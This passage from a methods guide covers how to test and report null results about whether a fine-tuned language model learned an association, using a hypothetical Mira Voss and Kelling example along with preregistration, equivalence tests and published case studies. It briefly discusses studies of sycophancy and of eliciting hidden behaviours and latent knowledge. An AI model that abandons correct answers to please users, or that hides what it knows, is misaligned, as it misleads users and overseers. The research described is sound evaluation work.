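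The testers should therefore choose the settings on planted associations and apply them unchanged to Voss. The planted associations must also be absent from the model's behaviour, because a method that amplifies an answer the model already gives may not work when later training has suppressed that answer. They can plant the associations, then train the model further until the behavioural tests no longer detect them. A control model gets the same further training but never learns the associations.

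### Does an association that nothing recovers count as learned?

Suppose the weight signal survives every control, but no prompt, graft or other alteration ever makes "Kelling" more likely after Voss's name. People disagree about whether such a model has learned where Voss lives.

On a functional view, the model has not learned the association, because learning one means that one item affects how the model handles the other, under at least some conditions. The best argument for this view is that a trace in the weights is too weak a test of learning. Nearly every training text changes the weights a little, and someone who knew the starting weights and every detail of the training might be able to work out from the change which text had caused it. If that were enough, a model would have learned almost everything it was ever trained on, and the distinction between exposure and learning would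 disappear.

On a storage view, the model may well have learned the association, because whether anyone can recover the association depends on the tools they have. If a new method recovers it from the same weights next year, the model will have learned nothing in the meantime, so the testers who said it had not learned the association will have been wrong. A stored association also matters in practice, because somebody who obtains the weights can alter them, and later fine-tuning might undo whatever blocks the answer. A company that has promised to delete a person's address therefore has reason to care about a trace that no current prompt reveals.

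Some researchers write in ways that fit the storage view. Nief and colleagues say one limitation of their work is that a model might "know" something in a way that does not affect its next-token predictions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an AI system's beliefs as an internal causal model of the world, distinct from the answers it gives. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a system that reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always right. This theorem would make little sense if a system's beliefs were simply what it says.

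However, a defender of the functional view can accept all of this, because a belief can differ from an answer and still affect what the system does elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues themselves define an agent by how it would act under every possible change to its environment. They also note that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted, and use the word in its everyday sense.

Much of the disagreement is about how much help a recovery method may give. Enough changes to its weights can make any model name Kelling, even one that has never encountered the name Voss. A functional view that allowed unlimited changes would therefore credit every model with every association. The storage view has the same problem with decoders, since a complex enough one could "read" Kelling out of random numbers. Both views need to exclude methods that supply the answer themselves.

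With that restriction, they agree that the model had stored a fact if the fact returns after a change containing no information about it, because the fact could make a difference under the right conditions. They still disagree about a trace that only a decoder built for this particular pair could find. Such a trace has no effect on what the model computes, so it doesn't meet the definition of an association. But testers can say only that their own methods recovered nothing, and even after that result, a strong weight signal can leave the association more likely than not, by the odds above.

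## How should a null result be reported?

Readers of a study on Mira Voss can't see the prompts the testers wrote and threw away, or the scoring rule they tried first. If the testers report only that the model "shows no association", readers can't tell whether the search used nine strategies or 40 versions of a single question.

### Fixing the plan before seeing the answers

Preregistration means filing a dated plan for a study, including how to judge the result, before looking at the data. Medical researchers have long done this for drug trials, and some language-model researchers have begun to. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, preregistered an audit of published claims about compressed models and cites two other examples from the same year. In one, Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered a study of which models the evaluation literature tests. In the other, Thomas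 and colleagues propose preregistering an analysis for a model that its developer hasn't released yet, so that nobody can adjust the analysis to suit the result.

For Mira Voss, the plan would need to settle seven things.

| What to fix | Example | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Voss and Kelling, in both directions | The testers find a link to a neighbouring town and report that |
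| Battery | The exact prompts and sampling settings | They add prompts until one works, or stop before one might |
| Scoring rule | Any mention of Kelling counts, misspelled or not | They decide whether "Keling" counts once they know which way it helps |
| Smallest effect that matters | A hit rate of 5% | They pick a margin just wide enough for their result |
| Control runs | 19 shuffled-pair runs and 59 planted associations | They leave out controls with inconvenient scores |
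| Stopping rule | One answer to each of 59 prompts per strategy | They continue until they get the answer they want |
| Verdicts | Conditions for present, absent and unresolved | They describe a middling result as whichever they expected |

The scoring rule deserves more care than it usually gets. Singh used two rules for extracting final answers to score the same outputs from one small model on a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other.

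The stopping rule can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model without the association guesses Kelling once in every 333 answers. Testers who keep sampling until they see the town will find it within 1,000 answers about 95% of the time. Suppose instead that a model has learned the association and names Kelling in 5% of its answers. A single run of 59 answers has only about a 5% chance of containing no mention of the town, but testers who do five separate runs and report the one with the fewest mentions will get a null result 22% of the time.

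The smallest effect that matters depends on how the result will be used, so no statistical method can determine it. A company that has promised never to reveal where people live might care about one answer in 10,000, while a researcher studying how models learn might ignore anything below 5%. Choosing a smaller effect also means asking more questions to show that two models differ by less than that amount. Halving it takes four times as many. Singh calculates that showing two models to be within three percentage points of each other on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, typically takes 962 questions, compared with 2,164 for two points and 8,656 for one.

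The possible verdicts should include "inconclusive". In one experiment, Singh tested whether changing the random sample of text used to prepare two compression methods could reverse which of them scored better. The rule, fixed beforehand, covered eight comparisons. The hypothesis would be supported if the ranking reversed in at least three of them, or if a second criterion, based on how much the scores varied, held in at least four. It would be disconfirmed only if the ranking reversed in at most one and the scores varied by less than half the gap between the methods in at least six. Any other result would be inconclusive. The ranking reversed in five comparisons, so the hypothesis was supported.

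Under a similar rule for Mira Voss, testers could report the association as present if Kelling's log-probability rises specifically after her name by more than in any of the 19 shuffled-pair runs, and does so again with fresh prompts. They would report it as absent above a hit rate of 5% if there is no such rise, no answer in any strategy names the town, and the battery detects all 59 planted associations. If they want to allow one miss, they need 93 planted associations to show the same 95% sensitivity. They would report any other outcome as unresolved.

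A good record shows how the plan changed. Singh added each change as a dated amendment and stated whether the results were already known. Singh also disclosed two pilot comparisons made before the plan existed, and kept all 99 results for those two pairs of models out of the headline figures. The testers in our example have already collected 1,000 answers, so they would have to disclose them and apply the plan only to new prompts.

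### Can anyone plan a search for the unexpected?

Researchers often discover during testing how to elicit a hidden behaviour. In the AuditBench experiments, having a model write the user's message exposed a behaviour that ordinary chat rarely revealed. A plan written on the first day might well have left that method out. If preregistration barred researchers from adding it later, their null result would be weaker evidence than one from a team that had adapted its methods during testing.

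The usual reply is that exploration and confirmation can use separate material. Testers can try any method they like on models with planted associations, and with prompts about people in the training texts other than Voss. They then fix the test battery and test the model with new prompts about her. Singh similarly ran a small exploratory study of scoring and prompt settings, using questions kept separate from the confirmatory ones. Its results could not change any confirmatory analysis.

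This reply works better for hits than for nulls. If an exploratory prompt brings out "Kelling", the testers can write new prompts of the same kind and see whether it comes up again, and whether the reference model also produces it. If they have explored for weeks and found nothing, a fixed battery gives them a clean count but probably little new information. They also have only one model to test, so they will learn which questions it declines while exploring it, and this will influence the prompts they write for the confirmatory part.

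Preregistration also doesn't make a test more sensitive. A plan to ask 40 paraphrases of one direct question would be easy to file and follow, but the null result would be as weak as it would have been without preregistration. If somebody finds a prompt that reliably elicits "Kelling" after the preregistered battery has found nothing, the report should include that result, even though the prompt was not in the plan.

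### Listing every probe

If each of 300 probes has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a model without the association will produce three false alarms on average. A report that describes only one of them will make it look as if the model has learned the association.

Leaving prompts out can also create a null result. Suppose testers draft 60 prompts, and the model names Kelling in response to three of them while the reference model never does. The testers then reread the prompts, decide that 20 are badly worded, including those three, and report 40 prompts without a hit. Each deletion might be defensible, but together they remove all the evidence for the association.

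Testers sometimes need to drop a prompt, for instance because it reveals the town. They should decide this from the prompt's wording or the reference model's answers, before they see the fine-tuned model's answers. The published list should still include the prompt, with the reason for dropping it.

Software can drop results without anyone deciding to. To check a large collection of comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh wrote new code from the text of the protocol and recalculated ten of them. All 262 values matched, but the check also revealed that the original code had silently skipped hundreds of other comparisons, because it looked only at the latest test run for each model and couldn't read a newer file format. Rerunning that code would have reproduced every number without exposing the problem. The skipped runs tended to involve popular models that people had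 tested again, so the losses weren't random. Fixing the code raised the number of comparisons analysed from 1,254 to 1,807.

A test can also miss evidence when a model's answers are unfinished. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon its answer when the user objects. In two of their conditions, nearly 90% of one model's replies reached the length limit. A reply that stops before giving a final answer counts as not giving in, so the model would have looked firmer than it was. The researchers published the results from these conditions but based no claims on them.

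The list also determines how strict the statistics should be. One of Gupta and colleagues' main findings has a p-value of 0.0059. They corrected for multiple testing by a method whose threshold depends on how many tests count as one family. The finding passed when they counted only the six tests they consider primary (threshold 0.0167), but failed when they counted all 41 tests in the main analysis (threshold 0.0021) or only the 13 from the same experiment. They argue that robustness checks and repetitions shouldn't count against a main hypothesis, which is reasonable, but a different team could have classified the tests differently. They report all three versions, so readers can choose.

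### An audit of claims that nothing changed

Developers compress models by storing their weights with less precision, and often say the compressed model is "near-lossless". This is a null claim, much like saying that fine-tuning did not teach a model where Mira Voss lives. Singh collected 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and company documents, and found 16 eligible for the audit.

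None of the 16 sources stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. None published the item-by-item results behind its claim, although three did so for other tasks. Five gave too little information for Singh to work out whether the evaluation was large enough.

Item-by-item results matter because totals can hide changes. In Singh's example, the scores of two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over five repetitions, one version alone was right on 9.1% of the problems and the other alone on 8.5%, so almost all of the disagreement cancelled out in the total.

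The amount of disagreement also determines how many items a test of equivalence needs. If d is the share of items on which exactly one of the models is right, and m is the margin, then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

gives the number needed for an 80% chance of showing that the models differ by less than m, if they truly don't differ at all. In the example, d is 0.177 and m is 0.02, so the comparison needed about 2,730 problems.

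The testers could use the same formula for four-option questions about towns. If the fine-tuned model and the reference model disagree in this sense on 10% of questions, a margin of five points requires about 250 questions. If the testers treated the two sets of answers as unrelated and assumed both models were guessing, they would estimate that they needed about 930.

Singh's protocol labelled a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if its evaluation was too small to support it at a margin of two percentage points, or at the claim's own margin if it stated one. Singh first applied the two-point margin throughout and found one such claim among the 12 that could be assessed. Singh then reread the rule and used the largest difference each source had reported as its margin. The count rose to five, then fell to four when one claim proved unsuitable for the method, and the figure of four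 was public for ten days. Singh withdrew this reading in a dated amendment because the reported differences were results, and no source had adopted one as its margin. The final count was one claim out of 11.

Even that one is doubtful. It comes from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, where the evaluation used 1,838 items and Singh estimated that 2,010 were needed. The estimate assumes a disagreement rate of 13% because the paper doesn't report one. At a rate below 11.9%, 1,838 items would have been enough, and about 44% of the comparisons on which the assumption is based had rates that low.

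So none of the claims can confidently be called preregistered. Ten of the 11 evaluations were large enough to test a two-point margin. Their main fault was that they neither stated a margin nor released the data for others to test one. Preregistration didn't stop Singh from misreading the plan, but the fixed text made it possible to identify the mistake, and the amendments let readers follow the count from one to five to four and back to one. The audit is a one-person project that used language models to extract the details of each claim, and Singh says 16 sources can't show how common these faults are.

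### Confirmed and unresolved nulls

Gupta and colleagues sort non-significant results more carefully than most. Many sycophancy tests include an instruction to keep the answer short, so that a program can grade it. They moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question and measured how much this changed how often the model gave in. They report three equivalence tests.

| Model and task | Change in giving in | Bound | Label |
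|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +0.7 points | ±4.5 points | Confirmed null |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | −7.8 points | ±15.2 points | Unresolved, not confirmed null |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +19.0 points | ±4.5 points | Not equivalent to zero |

The confirmed null is based on 196 questions and a bound set beforehand. The equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.04, and in a separate calculation the data were about 12 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Many papers would have reported both Qwen3-4B results only as "no significant effect".

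The bounds are less convincing than the labels. The second bound is wider because that test had fewer questions (36). A bound should be set by how large a change would matter, but one that widens as the sample shrinks reflects what the study could detect. By the 4.5-point standard, a change of 7.8 points would matter. "Unresolved" is still the right label. The p-values are another reason to use it, since the paper gives 0.017 for this comparison in one table and 0.1025 in another. Readers with the item-by-item results could check which is right.

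The confirmed null also covers only one version of the prompt. When the user's objection named a specific answer, moving the instruction lowered the same model's rate by 4.8 points. This difference is not significant (p = 0.26), but the estimate is outside the 4.5-point bound, so it is not a confirmed null either.

### How one null claim narrowed

*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports a failure to learn an association. Four models were fine-tuned on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and, in a separate document, "Hay was born in Showing". The models answered questions about each fact almost perfectly. They could usually also say where Russ's spouse was born if they could write out their reasoning, but when they had to answer at once, their accuracy was no better than chance.

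This was a strong null by the standards of the field. The researchers wrote each question and answer in 30 wordings and trained the models on 450 worked examples about other couples, so the models had seen what kind of answer to give. For two models, they also measured the loss on the right answer (its negative log-probability) and found it was almost the same as for a randomly chosen answer. The models did sometimes succeed when both facts had appeared in the same document, which served as a rough positive control.

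The subtitle said that models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn A→C", and the abstract suggested that language models lack a general ability to reason this way. The evidence for these claims was thinner. Balesni and colleagues had also tested nine large models on real facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed completely in over half of the question categories but had some success in the rest. The researchers suggested that the successes came from pairs of facts that had appeared together in the original training data, which was plausible but untested.

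The current version of the paper, now titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first version 2024), includes such a test. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts that led to real ones, for example that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as what year her favourite language was released. No training document could have linked the woman to that year. Over 17 sets of facts, the model answered correctly without written reasoning about 20% of the time. It got the real facts themselves right only about 65% of the time, so it reached roughly a third of the accuracy that its recall of those facts allowed.

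The original null result held, since models still scored near zero when both facts were invented and came from separate documents, but the paper dropped its general claim. The abstract now says that language models are "undeniably capable" of this kind of reasoning, and the conclusion warns that negative results may come from an artificial set-up.

Later work suggests that even the narrower claim should be qualified by how the model was trained. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to be given, whereas the second step of the reasoning needs the middle item as something to look up. Models trained on facts written in the second way reportedly combine them more often than facts they already knew. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models combine facts reliably when the second step follows the pattern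 of their training and always fail when it does not. It also finds that a different training method greatly improves results in the failing cases. The prompt matters too. In Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, newer models did steadily better without written reasoning when the prompt contained filler text or repeated the problem.

Limits on a null claim belong in the title and abstract as well as in the methods. The paper's first version included these limits, but a reader who saw only the title would have inferred a much broader claim. No correction would have been needed if it had claimed only that four models, fine-tuned on separate question-and-answer pairs about invented couples, could not combine the facts without writing out their reasoning.

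### What a report should contain

Singh proposes a reporting standard in which researchers state a margin, run the paired equivalence test at that margin, report how many individual answers changed as well as the overall difference, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the item-by-item results. For tests of sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues also recommend checking whether one condition names an answer that another doesn't, checking where each instruction appears in the prompt, and reporting changes towards and away from the right answer separately. The check for named answers applies to Mira Voss, because a prompt that mentions Kelling can't be compared with one that doesn't.

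Neither list covers how hard the researchers tried to bring out the behaviour. That omission is reasonable when comparing two scores on a fixed test, but a null result about an association depends on that effort. A report should therefore state how many prompts were used for each strategy, who or what wrote them, and whether the testers revised them after seeing answers. It should also state which strategies the testers left out and whether they could read the model's probabilities or retrain it. Naming the available strategies is not enough, since the AuditBench agent often had a useful tool and never used it. The most informative single figure is the share of planted associations that the same battery of tests detected.

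Here is how a short report on Mira Voss might read, with invented results.

> This study tested whether fine-tuning had linked Mira Voss to the town of Kelling. The battery, fixed in advance, had 59 prompts for each of six strategies, with one answer per prompt at a temperature of 1. None of the 354 answers named Kelling, which rules out a hit rate above 5% for each strategy with 95% confidence. The same battery detected 47 of 59 associations planted with similar texts, a sensitivity of 80% (interval 67% to 89%). The testers dropped 12 draft prompts because the reference model answered "Kelling" to them. The published list includes these prompts and 1,000 answers from an earlier pilot. The testers did not retrain the model or examine its weights. The plan allowed a verdict of absence only if the battery detected all 59 planted associations, so the verdict is "unresolved".

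Because the report states the test's sensitivity rather than only "no association found", readers can work out how much this null result should lower their own odds that the model learned the association.

The table lists wordings for results of different strength. The bounds and percentages are examples.

| Wording | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "Not detected by these probes" | A full list of probes, including dropped ones, with settings and scoring rule, and no more hits than the reference model |
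| "Not detected by a battery that finds 80% of similar planted associations" | The same, plus positive controls that match the suspected texts, and an interval for the sensitivity |
| "Unresolved" | Results compatible both with no effect and with one large enough to matter, a battery that misses too many planted associations, or a conflict between weights and behaviour |
| "Named in fewer than 5% of answers to direct questions" | At least 59 independent direct questions without a hit, and a scoring rule that would recognise the town in any likely form |
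| "No average rise in probability above 1.3-fold on these prompts" | Log-probabilities compared with those of other towns and after other people's names, with an exclusion bound |
| "Absent above this bound" | An exclusion bound no higher than the margin fixed in advance, for every strategy in the battery; near-certain detection of planted associations of that strength; and no unexplained signal in the weights, if the testers examined them |
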